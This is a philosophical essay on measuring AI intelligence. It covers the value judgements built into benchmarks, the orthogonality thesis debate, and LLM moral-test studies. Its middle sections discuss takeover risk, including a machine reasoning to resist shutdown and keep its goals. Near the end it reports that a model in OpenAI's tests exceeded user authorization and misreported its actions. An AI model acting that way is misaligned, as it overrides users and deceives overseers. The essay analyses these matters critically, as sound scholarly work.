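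There is also a scientific difficulty, which doesn't depend on the character of the people who signed. As *The General Intelligence of Robots* points out, "general intelligence" can mean the ability to use one's knowledge for many different tasks, or it can mean *g*. GPT-4's successes in law and medicine are evidence of the first. They can't be evidence of *g*, because *g* is a pattern in how scores vary across many test-takers, and a single model can't show such a pattern however many tests it takes. This is easy to miss when using a definition that psychologists wrote with human beings in mind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the research on human testing, even though some of their disagreements closely resemble psychologists' earlier ones about *g*.

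### Choosing the tasks

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think measuring intelligence would involve value judgements even if the practice had no ugly history. They argue that calling a machine more or less intelligent, like calling a person so, uses a "thick concept", one that both describes and evaluates. Their reason is that a benchmark describes what a model did and also rates how successful it was.

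This is a little hasty, since success is not always something to approve of. People can call someone a "good robber", to use Aquinas's example, without approving of robbery. Engineers can likewise rate a model as successful at a task they wish no model could do. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li have a better argument, about how engineers choose the tasks.

Suppose a city council is choosing between two models, Alder and Birch, to answer telephone calls from its tenants. Testers score both models out of 100 in the two languages most of the tenants speak.

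| Model | English | Bengali | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Birch | 84 | 80 | 82 |

Alder wins on a benchmark that contains only English, and Birch wins if English and Bengali count equally. The ranking reverses without any change to either model, just as new weights reversed the ranking of the agents with the levers and the maze. How much Bengali ought to count depends on who the tenants are and how bad it would be if some of them couldn't get a broken boiler fixed, so an engineer can't discover it by studying the models more closely.

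Real benchmarks involve the same sort of choice. SuperGLUE, an influential language test, averaged scores across eight tasks. Its makers wanted to measure progress towards "general-purpose" language understanding in English, but critics cited by Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li found that they had chosen the tasks largely for convenience. HELM, a later benchmark, included a test of whether models can detect abusive language and reported several kinds of result. Its makers said openly that social values had guided their choices.

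People sometimes need a single ranking to make a decision easier, but producing one also requires a judgement about how much strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that any way of reducing general intelligence to a single quantity is arbitrary.

Even engineers who ignore whether a system's goals are good have to decide which goals to test it on, and no agreed definition of intelligence settles that choice. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions, and Legg and Hutter's own all-inclusive formula still requires someone to choose how much weight each task gets.

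Values also affect how researchers check whether a test is good. Psychologists often defend IQ tests by showing that the scores predict exam results, jobs and health, outcomes they chose because people care about them. The council could check its models against the number of calls they finish in an hour or the number of repairs that get done. A model that hurries tenants off the line might do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

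Using a benchmark can also help to make it look right. If a school gives more teaching to children with high scores, those children will probably do better later, and the test will seem to have predicted it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li see a similar danger in AI. Computer vision models rely much more on texture and much less on shape than people do when recognizing objects. The standard tests don't penalize this, so engineers have little reason to try anything else. Nobody knows whether different tests would have led to better models, as Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li more or less concede.

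Definitions of artificial general intelligence show the same variety of values on a larger scale. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". None of the other definitions compared in Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* mentions economic value. The technology executive Mustafa Suleyman has proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, while Steve Wozniak of Apple suggested testing whether it can walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A machine might easily pass one test and fail the other. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that choosing such a test means deciding which abilities are worth having, though people often present the choice as purely technical. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds that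 the goal hasn't united researchers, who disagree about what AGI is and whose values and incentives lie behind its pursuit.

### What the engineers can say in reply

An engineer can accept almost all of this and still insist that her measurements are objective. Somebody chose the decathlon's ten events and decided how many points a high jump was worth. Other choices would sometimes have produced other winners, but who has the most points under the existing rules isn't a matter of opinion. Likewise, a councillor who thinks Bengali shouldn't count at all has to agree that Birch scored 82 when both languages counted equally. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves think that only the evidence should decide the result once researchers have settled what to test and how.

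The origin of an idea doesn't settle what people mean by it now, either. Galton also helped invent the statistical idea of correlation, and a weather forecaster who uses it isn't committed to eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents a paper in which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres connect the pursuit of AGI with eugenics. Even if they are right about the history, that wouldn't show that an engineer who tests a model on law exams has any view about who should have children. The history is a good reason to check for old assumptions, such as the idea that all minds can be ranked on one scale, but a critic has to find them in what engineers do today.

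These replies seem correct as far as they go, but people rarely say "Birch scored 82 on this test" without adding that it is more intelligent.

### Mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls statements of this kind *mixed claims*. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes are correlated with lower well-being. Researchers can gather evidence for or against this, but first they have to decide whether well-being means feeling cheerful, being satisfied with one's life or functioning well, and that is partly a decision about what is good for people.

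Alexandrova's examples are mostly about well-being, but the idea extends to intelligence. "Training on more languages makes models more intelligent" is a mixed claim if the speaker has defined intelligence by the tasks they think worth doing. Alexandrova distinguishes this from choosing a topic because it matters. If a council tests models on tenants' calls because it cares about tenants, it has chosen a topic, and "Birch mended more boilers" would be an ordinary factual report. The value judgement becomes part of the claim when the council defines "intelligent" as being good at what tenants need.

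An obvious remedy, which Alexandrova traces to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to put the definition into the claim: "If intelligence means the average of the English and Bengali scores, then Birch is more intelligent than Alder." Someone who thinks the definition is silly can still agree that the whole sentence is true.

Alexandrova doesn't think this removes the value judgements, because researchers still have to decide which definition to put after the "if". She also argues that researchers keep facing such decisions as they work. The council's testers would have to decide whether a rude but correct answer is better than a polite but useless one, and whether to deduct marks when a model misunderstands an elderly caller with a strong accent. In her view, researchers also learn about values from the facts they study, so they shouldn't leave every such decision to philosophers or politicians.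 Someone who has listened to hundreds of tenants' calls probably knows something about what makes an answer good.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends the remedy. He points out that researchers can use a definition without endorsing it, perhaps because nobody has studied it yet, and that philosophers and politicians who take their job seriously would ask the researchers what they learned. He also argues that stating the definition helps with the two dangers that worry Alexandrova most, which she calls inattention and imposition. Inattention means that scientists don't notice they have made a value judgement. Imposition means that they build in a standard that the people concerned have good reason to reject.

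Peters seems right about any single claim stated with its "if". The council can know which model has the higher average without agreeing about what intelligence is. But the "if" is easily dropped. The advertisement may omit a condition that the testers state carefully, and the headline about computers reading better than humans had no such condition. Even when the "if" is included, the claim doesn't settle which definition the council should act on.

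Suppose Alder's makers advertise it as the most intelligent model on the market because of its score on the English test, and the council buys it. A tenant who speaks only Bengali then phones about her boiler in January and can't make herself understood. She can fairly complain that the council used a test score in place of a decision about which tenants mattered, and that nobody asked her. She doesn't have to show that the score was wrong, or that the makers or Galton were prejudiced. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova argues that the legitimacy of such a science depends on making its value judgements openly and including the people they affect. For the council, that would have meant asking tenants what they needed before deciding how much each language should count.

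## Does greater intelligence bring better goals?

A council that consulted its tenants could choose fairer tests, but those tests would still measure only how well a model did the jobs people gave it. None of the engineers' measures shows whether a system's own goals are good, if it has any. This would hardly matter if systems developed good goals just by becoming more capable.

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total and found that people infer moral competence, and even moral motivation, from a machine's intelligence. In two of the studies, some participants rated an imaginary AI, read that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent, and then rated it again. They rated it as more moral than before but also as more dangerous, so their view of it hadn't simply become more favorable.

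The expectation that greater intelligence brings better goals makes some sense for human beings. A man who has spent ten years getting even with his neighbour over a hedge may think hard about it and see that he has wasted those years. If he had been more intelligent, he might have seen this sooner, or he might have pursued the feud more effectively.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that however intelligent a machine becomes, it could still pursue a trivial goal. He distinguishes a *final goal*, which an agent pursues for its own sake, from an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only as a means to something else. His *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, whatever its level of intelligence. The name comes from the axes of a graph, which are orthogonal, or at right angles, so a point's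 position along one axis doesn't limit its position along the other. An AI far more intelligent than any person might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal in its memory. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

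Bostrom defines "intelligence" roughly as the capacity for *instrumental reasoning*, working out effective means to ends that are taken as given. This is close to Aristotle's cleverness, and Legg and Hutter's formula gives higher scores for it. Part of the thesis follows directly from the definition, because if intelligence is only skill at finding means, an agent is no less intelligent for having a bad end, however bad it is.

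Bostrom illustrates this with a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about pain as much as anyone, except for pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday over a wasp sting on Monday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man may still be excellent at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Similarly, he says that even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, a brilliant planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

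But a definition doesn't establish which agents could exist. We define height without mentioning weight, and it doesn't follow that a man two metres tall could weigh twenty kilos. The substantive part of the thesis is that becoming very good at planning would not force an agent's final goals to change or prevent it from having bad ones in the first place.

Bostrom argues for this only briefly. He says a search for the best plan can serve any goal, so a better search needn't favour one goal over another. Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would also support the claim, since an agent could then learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new desire. But Bostrom doesn't think his argument depends on Hume's view, because even if beliefs can motivate, an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or could be extremely intelligent without forming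 beliefs of the motivating kind.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis at more length. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, first as theoretical agents such as AIXI and then as physically possible ones. The theoretical case is easy because AIXI pursues whatever reward it gets. But nobody can build AIXI, so the argument depends on the physical case. In a version of the paper he posted online, he also remarks that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term. Few people would expect extreme efficiency to make a machine kind, but he keeps "intelligence" because it is well established.

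*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains the thesis roughly as the claim that great skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Intelligent systems could still usually have good goals, though the thesis is easy to mistake for the stronger claim that intelligence makes no difference to goals. Similarly, smoking doesn't guarantee an early death, since some people smoke all their lives and die at ninety-five, but smoking still raises the risk. Bostrom points out that his claim is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal might be difficult in practice.

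Other writers sometimes draw more from the orthogonality thesis than it supports. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that wisdom, which includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, isn't just intelligence with more computing power, since orthogonality would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. But Bostrom's definition of intelligence already excludes wisdom, so showing that real systems can be intelligent without being wise also requires defending the substantive part of the thesis.

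### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

The thesis matters mostly because of an argument about danger, which Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

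They think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that the charitable readings use "intelligence" in different senses. If so, the argument would fail in the same way as the argument that the more intelligent should guide the less intelligent.

In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means *general intelligence*, the sort that human beings have, only more of it. Bostrom himself defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the second premise, he stipulates that the word means *instrumental intelligence*, which serves a given goal and never questions it. General intelligence may well include the instrumental kind, but then the second premise is true only of that part of the general intelligence described in the first.

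The obvious remedy is to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout. Müller and Cannon first try general intelligence, and find that this makes the second premise doubtful. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and sometimes act on the revision. A woman raised to care only about paperclips could come to wonder whether they were worth it, and a far greater intellect should be able to do the same. Anyone who denies that a superintelligence would change its goals in this way has to say that it couldn't or wouldn't reflect on them, that it would never revise them, or that it wouldn't act on the revision.

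If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon think the first premise is doubtful. AlphaGo already plays Go far better than people do, but it threatens nobody because it deals only with the game. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply and its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, and they compare it with the difference between a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They think a system that could widen its frame far enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent in the general's way, and they would find it odd if such a system could think about everything else but not about whether its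 goal was good.

They illustrate the oddity with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, massively improved Go program. They list fourteen thoughts and suggest that anyone who accepts the argument about danger must think the program could have the first four but not the other ten. The table gives the first four and some of the others, all slightly reworded.

| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly not accessible |
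|---|---|
| I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank | Winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I can't win if somebody turns me off | Some things are more important than my winning at Go |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances | Dominating the world may involve suffering and the violation of rights |
| I should kill all humans, because that would improve my chances | Other things being equal, killing all humans is bad |

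Müller and Cannon find the line between the columns arbitrary and consider two ways to justify it. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They reply that nobody who makes the argument about danger has openly assumed or defended this. The second is that the program might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. They think this would need substantial argument of its own.

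They conclude only that they haven't found a sound version of the argument. They accept that one may exist, and they think that badly designed or badly used instrumental systems could still do very significant damage.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks there is a sound version of the argument, or very nearly. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system good enough at achieving goals in the world at large could escape people's control, because keeping control of things is useful for almost any goal. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on ethics. But he thinks it might not reflect on its final goals very often, though he treats this as an open question. When it did, he thinks it would rarely or never revise them.

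Suppose a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It hasn't switched yet, so it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. If keeping its goal would lead to a trillion paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, it will keep its goal. People sometimes reason the same way. A father would refuse a pill that made him stop loving his children, even if he was sure he would be perfectly content afterwards, because he judges the offer by what he cares about now.

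The same reasoning can occasionally lead a machine to change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip machine and tells it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, its captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor comes across. If the machine agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of a hundred quadrillion paperclips. The machine agrees because that will result in more paperclips.

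Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use examples that depend in this way on the machine's surroundings. They point out that such cases refute only a strong form of the thesis, that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal could last whatever the surroundings. The cases don't refute the weak form, that nearly every pairing could last in at least some surroundings. Bostrom had also listed exceptions, including an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

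On AlphaGo+++, Häggström replies that "accessible" could mean two things. A thought is weakly accessible if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also come to accept it. A superintelligent Go program could consider every thought on the list, since people can, but it might not accept them. More intelligence makes it harder, for example, to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. And to an agent that cares only about Go, he says, "negative utility" just means fewer wins, so the claim that killing everyone has negative utility would be false if the number of wins stayed the same.

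The distinction is a good one, and it shows that Müller and Cannon were wrong to say that anyone who accepts the thesis must think the program can't have the thoughts in the right-hand column. Häggström's point about "negative utility" is less convincing. Some of those thoughts are about what is bad, and "bad" means the same thing when a Go program considers it. Similarly, a burglar who admits that burglary is wrong doesn't mean that it is inconvenient for burglars.

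The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) makes a simpler reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The program could accept all fourteen thoughts and carry on as before. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final *goals* can vary independently, and it leaves open whether intelligence and moral reasoning can. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about morality.

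This also helps answer the complaint that the line is arbitrary. The thoughts on the left are all about how to win, while some of those on the right are about whether winning matters. A general who gives up a battle to win the war is still thinking about means. An adult who lets a child win at chess, another of Müller and Cannon's examples, already wants the child to enjoy the game. A machine could therefore widen its frame a great deal without questioning its final goal. The argument about danger can use "intelligence" in a single sense, as skill at achieving goals across the whole world and not just on a board, so the charge of equivocation fails.

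But an ability that serves a goal can also change it, so Häggström goes too far when he suggests that all intelligence is instrumental. His reason is that it is hard to name any part of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal. A woman might learn French to sell wine, start reading French novels, and a few years later give up the wine trade to translate them. Her French would have led her to a new goal, which she didn't adopt as a way to sell more wine.

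Häggström's argument about keeping goals applies to an agent that has a definite final goal and consults it before allowing any change. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and find a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. He later admitted that this answer has "a bit of circularity", because he assumes that such stable goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending.

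Dung suggests two possible reasons why machines might hold to their goals more steadily than the wine merchant. People's most basic goals may be drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise either, or machines may simply differ from people in this respect. Müller, discussing his paper on an online forum under the name VCM, conceded that he and Cannon had "no theory of goals", and that there might have to be some immovable goal before anyone could judge anything. Häggström has shown that one sort of agent would have a strong reason to keep its goals, however intelligent it became, but neither side has shown what sort of goals a future system would have.

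### Would it help if there were moral truths?

*Moral realism* is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If it is true, a superintelligent machine might discover that covering the world in paperclips is wrong, much as it might discover a new theorem. But this discovery might not change what the machine does, just as many people know what a religion they don't belong to forbids and do it anyway.

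Häggström thinks moral truths could rescue us only if three conditions held: moral realism is correct, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover the moral truths, and discovering them moves it to act accordingly. The last condition is a form of *motivational internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. He calls the three conditions together the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that all three hold, but accepts that if they did, they would defeat most of his argument.

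Hume and Immanuel Kant disagreed about whether reason can supply the motive to act. Hume thought it can't. According to Müller and Cannon, Kant held that more rational or intelligent beings see better what is moral and are more motivated to do it. A Kantian might therefore hope that machines will become more moral as they become more intelligent.

But Kant's rational agent, besides finding means to her ends, asks whether she could want everybody to act on her principle. The paperclip machine can plan brilliantly without asking that, so the Kantian still has to show that anything skilled at planning would also reason in this way. Even if greater intelligence did change a machine's goals, it might move them towards something other than morality, such as curiosity.

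Moral realism and internalism are both respectable views. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

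He also argues that internalism wouldn't protect us even if it were true. A professor of ethics might give her students excellent advice about what they ought to do and be completely unmoved by it herself. Internalists usually accept that there could be such a woman, but say that she isn't sincerely making moral judgements and that she uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. In the same way, if a machine told us that killing was wrong and then killed everybody, internalism would imply only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

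An internalist could answer that a machine isn't superintelligent if it can't make moral judgements, because morality is one of the domains in which a superintelligence has to surpass us. This definition makes every superintelligence moral. We would then need another word for a machine that could outwit all of us and didn't care what happened to us, and we would have just as much reason to fear that machine.

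Häggström deals with his uncertainty by assigning probabilities. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent before considering the Tall Order, which she gives a one-in-five chance of being true. If the Tall Order would make catastrophe impossible, she should lower her estimate to 8 per cent.

Even if greater intelligence brought better goals, catastrophe might still be possible, because morality might not require our survival. If only the total amount of pleasure mattered, a perfectly moral machine might rearrange all available matter, ourselves included, into whatever form feels the most pleasure. In a passage Häggström quotes, Bostrom suggests letting it do this to almost the entire accessible universe while keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and other animals. A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) describes hypothetical machines that are designed to be friendly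 but come to realize that human beings don't matter. Morally better goals might therefore be much worse for us, though anyone who expects a superintelligence to discover this has already given up the idea that its goals would be arbitrary.

### Abilities that might bring goals with them

Another objection to the thesis doesn't rely on moral truths. An agent may be unable to acquire certain abilities without already having certain goals or developing them in the process.

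*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This seems right about animals, but an intelligence can have values without any of them being good. The values that shaped a tick's senses, for example, are about finding warm blood. Engineers also don't have to build machines the way evolution built animals.

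The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, is more hopeful. He suggests that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice what matters for understanding the world depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, an artificial system with high general intelligence might also be sensitive to moral features, and engineers might not be able to remove this sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. This would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a ruthless superintelligence would be unlikely but still possible.

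Dung answers Railton as he answers Müller and Cannon, that sensitivity to moral features is an ability and not a goal. The swindler who telephones retired people is extremely sensitive to loneliness and shame, and he uses that sensitivity to make his living. This answer is weaker against Railton, though, because Railton's point is about which traits usually develop together. Assessing that requires knowing how minds actually develop, which a single example like the swindler can't show.

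In a summary of his paper, Dung repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This suggests that intelligence may improve people's goals, but some did support the Nazis, including the Nobel Prize-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark. Great scientists also differ from other people in more than intelligence. Many had studied abroad and had colleagues whom the Nazis drove out. They all also reasoned from human feelings, developed while growing up with parents and friends, that a machine may not share.

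### Evidence from present systems

Dung finds some support for the thesis in how engineers train AI. In *reinforcement learning*, engineers specify a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as it can. They can train a system to be excellent at collecting almost any reward, if it isn't too rare. Some game-playing systems have scored points by moving in circles indefinitely, and their skill didn't lead them to aim at something more sensible.

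Games, however, are much simpler than the real world. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward to train a system to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems, and he notes that his reasoning may not apply to systems trained in other ways. A system's goal may also differ from its reward, since the system might learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward in training. But that possibility is no reason to expect it to pursue what is morally good.

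Myers and Everett, however, say there is growing evidence that among the AI systems now in use, the more capable ones tend to agree better with people's moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to companies' work to make their models safe, such as training them on people's ratings of their answers, and say that capable models without such training don't show the same agreement. If they are right, greater capability does not by itself bring this agreement. In any case, a model that agrees with people's moral judgements doesn't necessarily have good goals.

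A recent case shows that a model can become more capable and behave worse. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in OpenAI's own tests the model tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect. The model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

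The model was more capable at complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. The improvement and the failure may be connected. If an apprentice plumber who goes home whenever a customer's door is locked learns to be more persistent, he might start climbing in through the window. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the decision, that it is difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

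If the reports are accurate, this case refutes the claim that greater capability automatically brings better conduct, but not the claim that it usually does. The reports rest on journalists' accounts of OpenAI's own tests.

The result also does not prove the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about nearly every combination of intelligence level and final goal, including levels no machine has reached. GPT-6.1 Astra is at most one example, and perhaps not even that, because the tests examined its behavior rather than its final goals, if it has any. It may have overstepped because it misjudged what users had allowed, or because its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks.

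A Kantian could also say that the model wasn't yet intelligent enough to see what it ought to do. The events at OpenAI don't rule this out. But if good goals appear only above some very high level of intelligence, people will first have to deal with the systems below that level, including some that are already better than people at many things.

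## Do high scores on moral tests show moral understanding?

A machine could write excellent papers on ethics without caring about morality or understanding what it wrote. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, already give moral advice that many people prefer to a human adviser's, and they do well on tests of emotional intelligence. These results show that the models give good answers, but concluding that they understand morality requires the further assumption that giving good answers takes understanding. Philosophers were arguing against that assumption decades before anyone had such results.

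### Good answers from a man who can't read them

In his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs", the philosopher John Searle introduced the *Chinese Room* argument. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and copies out other shapes in reply. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he still doesn't understand a word of it. A computer also follows rules about the shapes of symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself be enough for understanding.

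Suppose one of the slips of paper contains a moral question. A woman asks whether she should tell her sister that their father has cut her out of his will. The man in the room sends back a tactful and sensible answer. He doesn't know that he has given advice or that the woman has a sister.

The best-known objection, the *systems reply*, is that the man is only one part of the system. Just as a person can understand English even though no single brain cell does, the man, the rulebook and his notes might together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

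Defenders of the systems reply think that the man may be the wrong person to ask, because the memorized rules could support an understanding that he can't report in English. Rules that could produce good advice for the woman over a long correspondence would have to represent who is related to whom, what the father has done and who might get hurt, so the idea is less odd than it sounds. Searle says very little about the rulebook, and it is hard to trust anyone's intuition about a man who has memorized millions of pages of such rules.

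Turing had already considered the objection that a machine might talk well without thinking or feeling anything. He replied that we can't directly observe other people's thoughts or feelings either. We follow what he called a polite convention that everyone thinks, and he saw no reason to be stricter with machines.

There may be a reason, though, to treat the same words differently when they come from a machine. A woman who hears her brother talk sensibly about guilt knows that he has a brain like hers and grew up in the same house. His words are good evidence that he understands guilt partly because she knows how people come to say such things. She doesn't know how a machine comes to say them, so its words are weaker evidence of understanding, though still some evidence.

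In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block thought this machine had about as much intelligence as a toaster. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a machine arrives at its answers, not only on whether they are sensible.

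Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose the judge could choose from only a thousand remarks at each turn, and the conversation lasted thirty turns. The programmers would need replies for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

This doesn't refute Block, whose argument requires only that the machine be conceivable. But it matters for assessing real machines, because any machine that keeps up a long and unpredictable conversation must be doing something other than looking up whole replies, and that something might deserve to be called understanding. A machine could get full marks on a short published test, however, by using a table with one line for each question.

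### Which answer do people prefer?

People have since rated real answers to moral questions. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared answers from students and OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked GPT-4 and 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Some acts were harmful, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, while others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers kept the best student answer for each act and GPT-4's first answers.

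Then 286 American adults read the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. For each pair, they said which answer they agreed with more, which writer seemed more intelligent or more virtuous, and so on for ten qualities. Over the ten pairs, they chose the computer as more intelligent about three more times than the student, on average. The computer led by about one for virtue, and there was no difference for compassion. Only seven people guessed unprompted that a human hadn't written some of the answers.

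The participants then learned that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and had to identify it. Four-fifths of them got more than half the pairs right. So GPT-4 failed the moral version of Turing's test but passed a comparative version, in which the machine only has to seem at least as moral as a human. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they were better. They may also have recognised them because they were longer, a difference that about 70 per cent of participants mentioned. The same share mentioned word choice.

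GPT-4 is now an old model, and the task was easy, since few people need advice on whether armed robbery is wrong. The participants also judged which writer was the better person, based on a few sentences that most of them thought undergraduates had written. That judgement is hasty even about a student, and what little justification it has depends on the writer being a student.

Aharoni and colleagues themselves doubt that the model had moral intelligence. They note that it could tell harmful acts from merely unconventional ones, but so can criminal psychopaths. People often say that psychopaths "know the words but not the music". *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to the study, attributes the participants' preference to how the model's answers were written.

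In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and her colleagues set a harder comparison. The Decoder reports that in the first part, 501 people compared a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements with those of ordinary Americans and slightly preferred the model's. In the second part, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas sent in by *New York Times* readers. The advice came from either GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, or the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the newspaper's column The Ethicist. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

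The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that people who read quickly might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time. He doesn't see why their average opinion should be more reliable than Appiah's. An earlier study by Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School and his colleagues partly addresses this objection, because its judges included experts in ethics as well as students and people recruited online. The researchers found no significant difference in how valuable the judges considered Appiah's advice and GPT-4's.

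Terwiesch himself worries that it is hard to separate the quality of moral advice from how skillfully it is delivered. A persuasive adviser can also persuade people that his advice is good. Suppose a man asks whether he may stop visiting his difficult mother. One adviser gently tells him that he has done enough, and another bluntly tells him that he should visit her on Sunday. He may well rate the first adviser as more thoughtful, whichever is right.

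Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the text. *A moral Turing test*, a study that used older GPT-3.5 models, found that people were less likely to agree with a moral justification if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not that was true. Response length and typing errors also affected their agreement. So people in Dillion's study rated how good the advice seemed, which depends on both its quality and its persuasiveness. Each reader saw only some finished pieces of advice, so they weren't rating an ability.

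### Tests with an answer key

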